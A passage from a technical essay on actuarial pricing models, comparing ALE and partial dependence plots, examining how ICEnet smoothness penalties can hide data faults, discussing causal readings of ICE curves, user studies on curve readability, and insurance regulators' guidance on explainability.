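| C | 33 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| D | 38 | 50 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Average | | | 0.115 | 0.1225 | 0.1075 |

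The partial dependence curve in the last row rises between ages 20 and 30, which suggests that drivers become worse risks during their twenties. The rise comes entirely from the predictions of 0.05 and 0.03 for 20-year-olds with excellent scores, who don't exist.

For the first interval, the ALE calculation uses only drivers A and B, whose predictions change by −0.05 and −0.03, an average of −0.04. For the second, it uses only C and D, whose predictions change by −0.03 and −0.01, an average of −0.02. Adding up these averages gives a curve of 0, −0.04 and −0.06, which becomes 0.05, 0.01 and −0.01 after the shift. The curve falls throughout, as do the predictions for all four drivers near their real ages.

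Taking the difference between two predictions for the same driver removes the contribution of the score, at least where the effects of age and score are additive. Averaging the predictions for the real policies at each age would be simpler, but it would mix the two effects, since older drivers have lower predictions partly because of their better scores.

ALE also needs only two predictions per policy, however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence curve with 50 grid values needs 50. In Apley's test with 50 neural networks, the ALE curves were close to the true effects every time.

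It still uses some artificial rows. Driver A is 22, for example, but the calculation uses predictions at ages 20 and 30. Borgonovo and colleagues note that the new points are always within one interval width of the real ones. Narrower intervals bring them closer but leave fewer policies in each average.

ALE plots do not show individual curves. If a model predicts $x_1 x_2$, every ICE curve for $x_1$ is a straight line with slope $x_2$. If the two covariates are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, the average slope at a given $x_1$ is $0.9x_1$, which integrates to $0.45x_1^2$ plus a constant. The ALE plot is therefore a parabola, although no case has a curved effect. Apley warns against interpreting the effect of a single covariate in isolation when interactions are this strong.

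Averaging can also hide roughness. If the two kinds of driver from earlier, whose prices zigzag in opposite directions, were equally common at every age, their zigzags would cancel out in an ALE plot as they do in a partial dependence plot. An actuary looking for zigzags therefore needs each policy's own predictions, but only those near its real value, and these are the predictions in the Local ICEnet's windows.

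Heiß and colleagues compared the two average curves on simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 between two interacting covariates. They measured each curve's mean squared error against the corresponding curve of the true function, using the fifth of the cases that they had held back from training:

| Model and total number of cases | Partial dependence | ALE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, 1,250 | 0.3008 | 0.0471 |
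| Boosted trees, 10,000 | 0.1802 | 0.0054 |
| Splines with pairwise terms, 1,250 | 0.0089 | 0.0148 |

With boosted trees, ALE was far more accurate than partial dependence. Eight times as much data cut its error by almost 90 percent, compared with 40 percent for partial dependence. With the spline model, which extrapolated well because it had the same structure as the true function, ALE was slightly worse, mainly because it was more biased. Heiß and colleagues found that this bias generally shrinks as the sample grows, probably because fewer intervals contain no cases. ALE can also have higher variance. In a test of boosted trees with independent covariates, the variance of the ALE curve for a covariate with an interaction was 0.0937 on the held-back cases, compared with 0.0280 for partial dependence. Heiß and colleagues did not test neural networks, but Apley's results suggest that a network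 would behave more like the boosted trees.

### Checking a model with the quantity it was trained on

Richman and Wüthrich named their method ICEnet to emphasise its close link to ICE curves. That link makes the penalty effective but also makes the curves a poor test of the finished model.

Suppose an actuary thinks the true effect of age is equally likely to be smooth or to have a sharp jump, and a plain network produces a smooth curve 80 percent of the time if the effect is smooth and 20 percent of the time if it jumps. A smooth curve from this network then raises the probability that the effect is smooth from 50 to 80 percent. If an ICEnet with a heavy penalty produces a smooth curve 99 percent of the time in both cases, a smooth curve from the ICEnet leaves that probability at 50 percent.

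The percentages are invented, but the conclusion holds for any penalty strong enough to smooth both kinds of effect. A smooth curve from an ICEnet confirms that the code works and that the penalty weight is large enough. That may be enough to meet a commercial requirement, but it is not evidence that the shape is right. A bend is more informative because it remains despite the penalty.

Effect plots can also be deliberately made to look harmless, which is one reason Laub and colleagues give for preferring models that are interpretable by design.

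### Checks that can still fail

A useful check must test something the penalty didn't directly force. The most direct one is calibration at each level of a covariate, which compares predicted and actual claim counts for the policies at that level. It uses only real policies and outcomes, so it doesn't involve impossible customers. The predictions must be for the actual policies at each age. Plotting observed frequencies against the partial dependence curve would be misleading even for a perfect model, because real 60-year-olds have better scores than the average policy.

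Calibration is better at testing broad shapes than single-year dips. The French test set has 2,644 claims and 83 driver ages, or about 32 claims per age. A count of 32 typically varies by about 18 percent by chance, so a 3 percent zigzag is too small to detect. A ten-year age band has about 320 claims on average, which vary by less than 6 percent. Errors can also cancel within a band, for example if the model overcharges young drivers in cities and undercharges them in the country. Checking pairs of covariates would reveal this, but each group would have fewer claims.

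An actuary can also check values between grid points, for example by recomputing the differences for population density halfway between the percentiles used in training. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, thinner grids weakened both the ordinary penalty and the paper's own method, so this check is still needed with a better training method.

The path a customer follows over time is also off the grid, because at each renewal the driver and the car are a year older and the score has usually changed. Driver A's ICE curve falls from 0.21 at age 20 to 0.16 at age 30. But if ten years of careful driving bring A's score down to 60, the relevant prediction at 30 is driver C's 0.11. The ICEnet smooths each covariate separately and never computes a difference along this combined path. Since renewals were a main reason for smoothing, an actuary should plot some of these paths before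 approving the prices.

Checking the curves on unseen policies is a weaker test than it may seem. Richman and Wüthrich showed that the effect of the penalties carried over to their test policies, but a random test set contains much the same combinations of characteristics as the training set. Heiß and colleagues found that partial dependence curves had almost the same bias whether they used training or held-back cases, even for overfitted models. Their models had no penalty on the curves, so this may not hold for an ICEnet. Policies from a later year or a new market would be a harder test, especially if the actuary also has the claims data for them.

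Retraining from different random starting weights is informative mainly when the results differ. If ten ICEnets disagree about a curve, the data and the penalty together don't determine it, but if they agree, the penalty alone may be the reason. It also helps to train several plain networks, without the penalty. Where these agree on a bump that the ICEnets don't show, the penalty has probably overridden the data, and the actuary should look at the claims there. Where the plain networks disagree with one another, the ICEnet's smooth curve is one of many that would fit the data.

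### The model's price and the driver's risk

A curve can pass all these checks and still not show what would happen if someone changed the covariate in the real world. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box*, distinguishes explaining a machine from explaining the world. An ICE curve can explain the machine without assumptions about hidden common causes, because the network computes its prediction only from the row. If a clerk mistakenly enters a score of 50 instead of 100, the price will change exactly as the curve shows, but the customer's driving will stay the same because the score records past claims and doesn't cause future ones.

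Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that partial dependence has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, a standard way to estimate causal effects. They name three requirements for reading the plots causally, which are a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of causes to justify the adjustment, and a suitable plot. The second is the hardest to meet, because none of the covariates held fixed may be an effect of the covariate on the axis, and together they must account for every common cause of that covariate and the outcome. The adjustment needs real cases at every combination of values it uses, so extrapolation also undermines a causal reading.

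Driver age does not meet the first condition, because the bonus-malus score depends partly on how long someone has been driving. The ICE curve for age could at best show the effect of age with the score held fixed. Zhao and Hastie consider the name "individual conditional expectation" misleading because, when other covariates would change too, the curve is not the expected outcome for that individual, even if the model is perfect.

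A covariate's effect with the others held fixed can even have the opposite sign to its total effect. In the Boston housing data, prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres, but the ICE curves of a random forest fall with distance, with most of the drop very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people will pay more to live near work if everything else is equal, but that other things, such as crime, are usually worse there.

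In another of Zhao and Hastie's examples, the forest's ICE curves for air pollution are roughly flat until the concentration of nitrogen oxides reaches about 0.67 on the data's scale, where they all drop sharply. If pollution causes none of the other covariates, and those covariates account for all common causes of pollution and prices, the drop is an effect of pollution. It could also come from something missing from the data, and Zhao and Hastie call for further investigation. A strong smoothness penalty would have turned the drop into a gentle slope, and researchers would have had little reason to investigate.

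A causal reading is better justified in a randomised trial, because random assignment removes common causes of treatment and outcome, and a treatment can't change a patient's age or marital status at the start. Goldstein and colleagues read the ICE lines from their depression trial as showing how the same patient might have responded to the other treatment. Even then, the reading depends on how accurate the model's predictions are.

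An insurer that only sets prices doesn't need causal knowledge as long as its customers resemble past ones. It does need that knowledge if it tries to reduce accidents by changing customers' behaviour, for example by offering a discount to drivers who switch to a less powerful car. If cautious people choose less powerful cars, the curve for vehicle power may rise even though switching cars would prevent no accidents. Zhao and Hastie recommend using such curves to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

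## Whether smoother curves make a model easier to understand

A smooth curve from an ICEnet is weak evidence about how risk actually changes with age, but it could still be useful if it helps people understand the model. Many researchers treat smoothness as part of interpretability, and on that view smoothing trades some accuracy for understanding. Experiments with readers could test whether people do understand smoother curves better.

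### Smoothness as an interpretability penalty

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a general formula for training a model that people can understand. Training looks for the model $f$ that minimises

$$L(f) + C\,P(f),$$

where $L(f)$ is the average loss over the training cases and $P(f)$ is a penalty on models that are hard to interpret. The model may also have to satisfy strict constraints. The constant $C$ sets how much accuracy the modeller will give up for a lower penalty. The ICEnet fits this formula, with the Poisson deviance as the loss, the roughness of the ICE curves as the penalty and λ in place of $C$. A lattice that can only rise is an example of a strict constraint.

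The formula works with any penalty, even one unrelated to interpretability. Rudin and colleagues warn that its solutions may not be interpretable enough to use in practice. Their examples of penalties and constraints include sparsity and monotonicity but not smoothness, though they leave the list open to anything that matters in a particular field.

Laub and colleagues adapt the formula to insurance pricing, with a separate weight for each penalty. They call a pricing model interpretable if its internal causes and effects are transparent and easy to understand. They treat smoothness and monotonicity as practical requirements that a pricing model should meet "in addition to being interpretable". On this view, an additive model with jagged curves is already interpretable, because an actuary can see exactly what it does, and smoothing makes it more usable.

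Rudin and colleagues also dispute that an interpretable model has to be less accurate. They argue that people who understand a model find and correct mistakes in the data, which improves later versions of the model. This argument supports a smoothness penalty only if smoother curves help people find mistakes.

### Experiments with people who read curves

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) tested simplified curves on people recruited online. The method starts from an additive model, smooths some curves with a penalty on squared second derivatives, replaces others with straight lines, and drops weak covariates. The straight lines then appear as bars in a single chart.

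In the main study, 398 participants each saw one of three models of Boston house prices. These were a linear model shown as bars, the full additive model with a line graph for each covariate, and the simplified mixture. Participants studied the charts, drew the relationships from memory and matched charts to covariates. They then saw the charts again and answered what-if questions, such as how much the price would change if a covariate went from one value to another.

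| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Reading time | Shorter for the linear and simplified models than for the full model |
| Drawing from memory | Better for the linear and simplified models |
| Matching charts to covariates | No significant difference |
| Self-reported mental effort | No significant difference |
| What-if questions | Full model best, simplified model second, linear model worst |

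The last result matters most here because an ICE curve answers this kind of what-if question. People took longer to read the full set of curves and remembered them less well, but used them more accurately. The chart type probably explains much of this, since a reader can subtract two values on a line graph but has to multiply to use the bars. One participant complained about having to do so much of the maths.

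Some comments suggest that roughness was a problem. One participant found certain factors hard to remember because they "didn't seem much different from random noise". But the three displays also differed in the number of covariates and the type of chart, so the study can't isolate the effect of smoothing.

An earlier part of the same work, with 305 participants, measured reading times for 27 versions of the display. Abdul and colleagues counted the sections of each curve between turning points and expected curves with more sections to take longer to read. In a regression on the logarithm of reading time, the coefficient was 0.385 for each extra curved graph but −0.073 for each extra section. The negative coefficient probably arose because the number of sections rose almost in step with the number of graphs, so the regression could not separate the two effects. It is less likely that more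 bends made a graph quicker to read.

*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating the shape of a curve, because participants saw single plots with standardised axes and no information about the subject. The 144 plots came from three kinds of additive model fitted to 20 real data sets. A graph-reading test excluded 26 of the 83 recruits. The remaining 57 rated the mental effort of reading plots from 1 to 9, with at least 12 people rating each plot.

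The best predictor of a plot's average rating was its number of kinks, which Kruschel and colleagues define as local maxima and minima. Its logarithm explained 86.4 percent of the variance between plots, with this formula:

$$\text{effort} = 1.724 + 1.377\,\ln(1 + \text{kinks}).$$

Reducing a curve's kinks from 50 to 4 lowers its predicted effort from 7.14 to 3.94, so by the participants' own account the curve becomes much easier to read. Reducing them from 6 to 4 lowers predicted effort by less than half a point.

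However, a count of kinks is not what the ICEnet penalises. The table applies both measures to short falling or zigzagging curves, including the rough and smooth sequences from the worked example earlier:

| Predictions at five ages | Kinks | Predicted effort | Sum of squared third differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10, 0.09, 0.11, 0.08, 0.09 | 3 | 3.63 | 0.0145 |
| 0.100, 0.099, 0.101, 0.098, 0.099 | 3 | 3.63 | 0.000145 |
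| 0.10, 0.10, 0.08, 0.08, 0.06 | 0 | 1.72 | 0.0032 |
| 0.100, 0.095, 0.092, 0.090, 0.089 | 0 | 1.72 | 0.000001 |

The second curve is the first one shrunk to a tenth of its size. It has a much smaller penalty but just as many kinks, and the two look identical on a plot that stretches every curve to fill the frame. The third curve falls in steps and has no kinks, although its smoothness penalty is more than 20 times that of the second. A monotone curve never has kinks, so the monotonicity penalty targets this measure of effort more directly than the smoothness penalty does. Comparing a smoothed curve with the original also requires a fixed vertical axis, or the remaining wiggles will look as large as the old ones.

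Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that effort is different from understanding. A reader can find a curve easy to read and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In a preliminary analysis, they found that more participants misread values from plots rated as harder using their formula. This is the best sign in their study that kinks interfere with reading, though reading off a value is much simpler than judging a pricing model.

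A rough chart can also affect how people feel. *Quantifying Emotional Responses to Immutable Data Characteristics and Designer Choices* (2024) reports an experiment in which 50 participants rated jagged line charts, smoothed line charts and scatterplots of data with low, medium or high variance. Charts of more variable data caused more emotional arousal. A customer might well find a zigzagging price chart unsettling, but this has little to do with whether they understand it.

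ICE plots are harder to read than any of these charts, because the reader has to compare many curves. The user study in *FINCH* (2025), a tool for showing how several covariates jointly affect one prediction, suggests that the difficulty lies in understanding interactions. Participants quickly understood the display for a single covariate but struggled most with the display of interactions, although they had a lot of experience with machine learning and all but one knew partial dependence plots well. Smoothing the curves in an ICE plot removes some clutter, but the reader still has to work out why they cross.

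None of these experiments compares people who read a plain network's ICE curves with people who read an ICEnet's. A direct test would keep the data, the number of curves and the axes the same and vary only the penalty weight. Actuaries would predict price changes for unfamiliar customers and look for faults that the researchers had planted. Smoother curves would probably help them predict the price changes but could make the faults harder to find.

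### Faults that a smooth curve can hide

Suppose an insurer's software enters 40 whenever a driver's age is missing. Among 100,000 one-year policies, 900 belong to drivers who really are 40, with a claim frequency of 0.07, like drivers of nearby ages. Another 300 have a missing age and a frequency of 0.15. The average frequency at age 40 is then

$$\frac{900 \times 0.07 + 300 \times 0.15}{1{,}200} = 0.09.$$

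A network trained without a smoothness penalty could learn a spike of 0.02 in its predictions at age 40. The spike would look odd on an ICE plot, and a reviewer who asked about it might find the error.

An ICEnet would almost certainly remove the spike. The third differences around it are 0.02, −0.06, 0.06 and −0.02, and their squares sum to 0.008. At the weight of 10 that Richman and Wüthrich used for driver age, this adds 0.08 to the loss of every policy whose curve has the spike. Fitting the spike lowers the mean deviance by only about 0.00006, less than a thousandth as much. The finished curve would be easy to read but would show no sign of the missing ages. Real 40-year-olds would still pay slightly too much if the model spread the extra claims over neighbouring ages.

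A legal age limit can produce a real jump. If drivers had to pass a medical examination at 70 to keep their licence, the frequency might drop sharply at that age because the least fit drivers would stop driving. A smoothed curve would show a gradual decline through the late sixties and early seventies. A reviewer could explain that decline as older people driving less, and would feel that they understood the model better even though they had missed the examination's effect on the risk.

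In both examples, the ICE curve accurately describes the ICEnet's prices, but the reviewer loses information about the data. For Rudin and colleagues, an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and sometimes they should not. A penalty that removes signs of a fault makes that decision harder.

The sudden drop in Boston house prices at high pollution levels, described in the previous section, is an example of a sharp feature worth investigating, although it was not confirmed to be a fault.

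Besides training several plain networks, an insurer can look for faults in the raw claim frequencies before smoothing. In the example with missing ages, the insurer would see 108 claims at age 40 instead of the expected 84, an excess of about 2.6 standard deviations. With about 80 ages to inspect, chance alone could easily produce an excess that large at one of them, so the excess would justify checking the records but not changing the price.

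### What supervisors ask for

In the United States, each state regulates its own insurance prices. NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020) advises state regulators on how to check the models used to set those prices. Its best practices begin with the usual legal standard that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. They also advise reviewers to establish how the insurer can explain premium changes, whether each input is related to expected losses or expenses, and how the insurer handles missing values, errors and outliers.

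None of these best practices mentions smoothness, and the document is guidance that doesn't change the law. An insurer could explain even a sudden rise in a premium if it had a good reason, such as a legal age limit. The questions about missing values and errors are a reason to keep the rougher curves on file, because those curves may reveal such problems.

NAIC gives a better argument for smoothing in its discussion of credibility, the actuarial term for how far one can rely on data. A GLM effectively treats every segment as fully credible, even one with few policies. NAIC notes that penalised regression can build credibility into a GLM and help it generalise. A smoothness penalty does something similar for ages with little exposure, by making their predictions depend more on neighbouring ages. An insurer could defend the penalty to a reviewer on those grounds without claiming that it makes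 the network easier to understand.

The guidance is based on GLMs for car and home insurance. In a later appendix on GLMs with penalties, NAIC says its detailed questions might need to be adapted more deeply for other types of model, partly because some don't produce p-values. An insurer that files an ICEnet would therefore have to agree with the regulator on what evidence to provide.

NAMIC, a trade body for mutual insurers, objected in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* that a draft of the guidance required every rating factor to be causal or intuitive, which it said had no basis in law. A rule that effects must be intuitive would come much closer to requiring smooth and monotone curves than the best practices do.

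The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA)'s *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. It expects safeguards proportionate to the risk, and lists limited explainability among the reasons AI can create new risks or increase old ones. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), the Opinion introduces no new rules, so it can't have made smoothness a legal requirement.

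The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) told EIOPA that GLMs are transparent and fully explainable and should not face the same governance expectations as more complex models. That argument depends on a GLM having coefficients that an actuary can read. An ICEnet with perfectly smooth curves still has thousands of possible interactions and no such coefficients, so it would not qualify for lighter treatment on the same grounds.

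Under this guidance, smoothness is therefore useful for explaining prices but not required for approval. The same is true of monotonicity, unless an insurer has promised it to customers or a particular law requires it.

### What pricing teams ask for

For *Beyond Generalized Linear Models*, Reil (2024) interviewed five Dutch insurance practitioners about replacing GLMs with machine learning. All five valued GLMs for their explainability. One, who worked in data management at an insurer, said that when a premium differs from what the team expected, a GLM lets them trace the difference to its source. Several saw machine learning as a supplement to GLMs, and one suggested using it to select the covariates.

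The interview comment closest to the topic of smoothness came from a car insurance product manager, who said that advisers expect similar premiums for similar risks. Large price fluctuations would make it harder for advisers to give reliable quotes and could damage their clients' trust.

The zigzag premium fails that test, but a model with a smoothness penalty can fail it too. A premium that rises by €60 with every year of age has third differences of zero, yet it charges a 45-year-old €300 more than a 40-year-old. The advisers want a limit on the size of each step, which is closer to the slope limit of Kitouni and colleagues than to the ICEnet's penalty. An insurer with this aim should directly measure the largest price change between neighbouring customers. Five interviews are too few to tell how many insurers share this aim.
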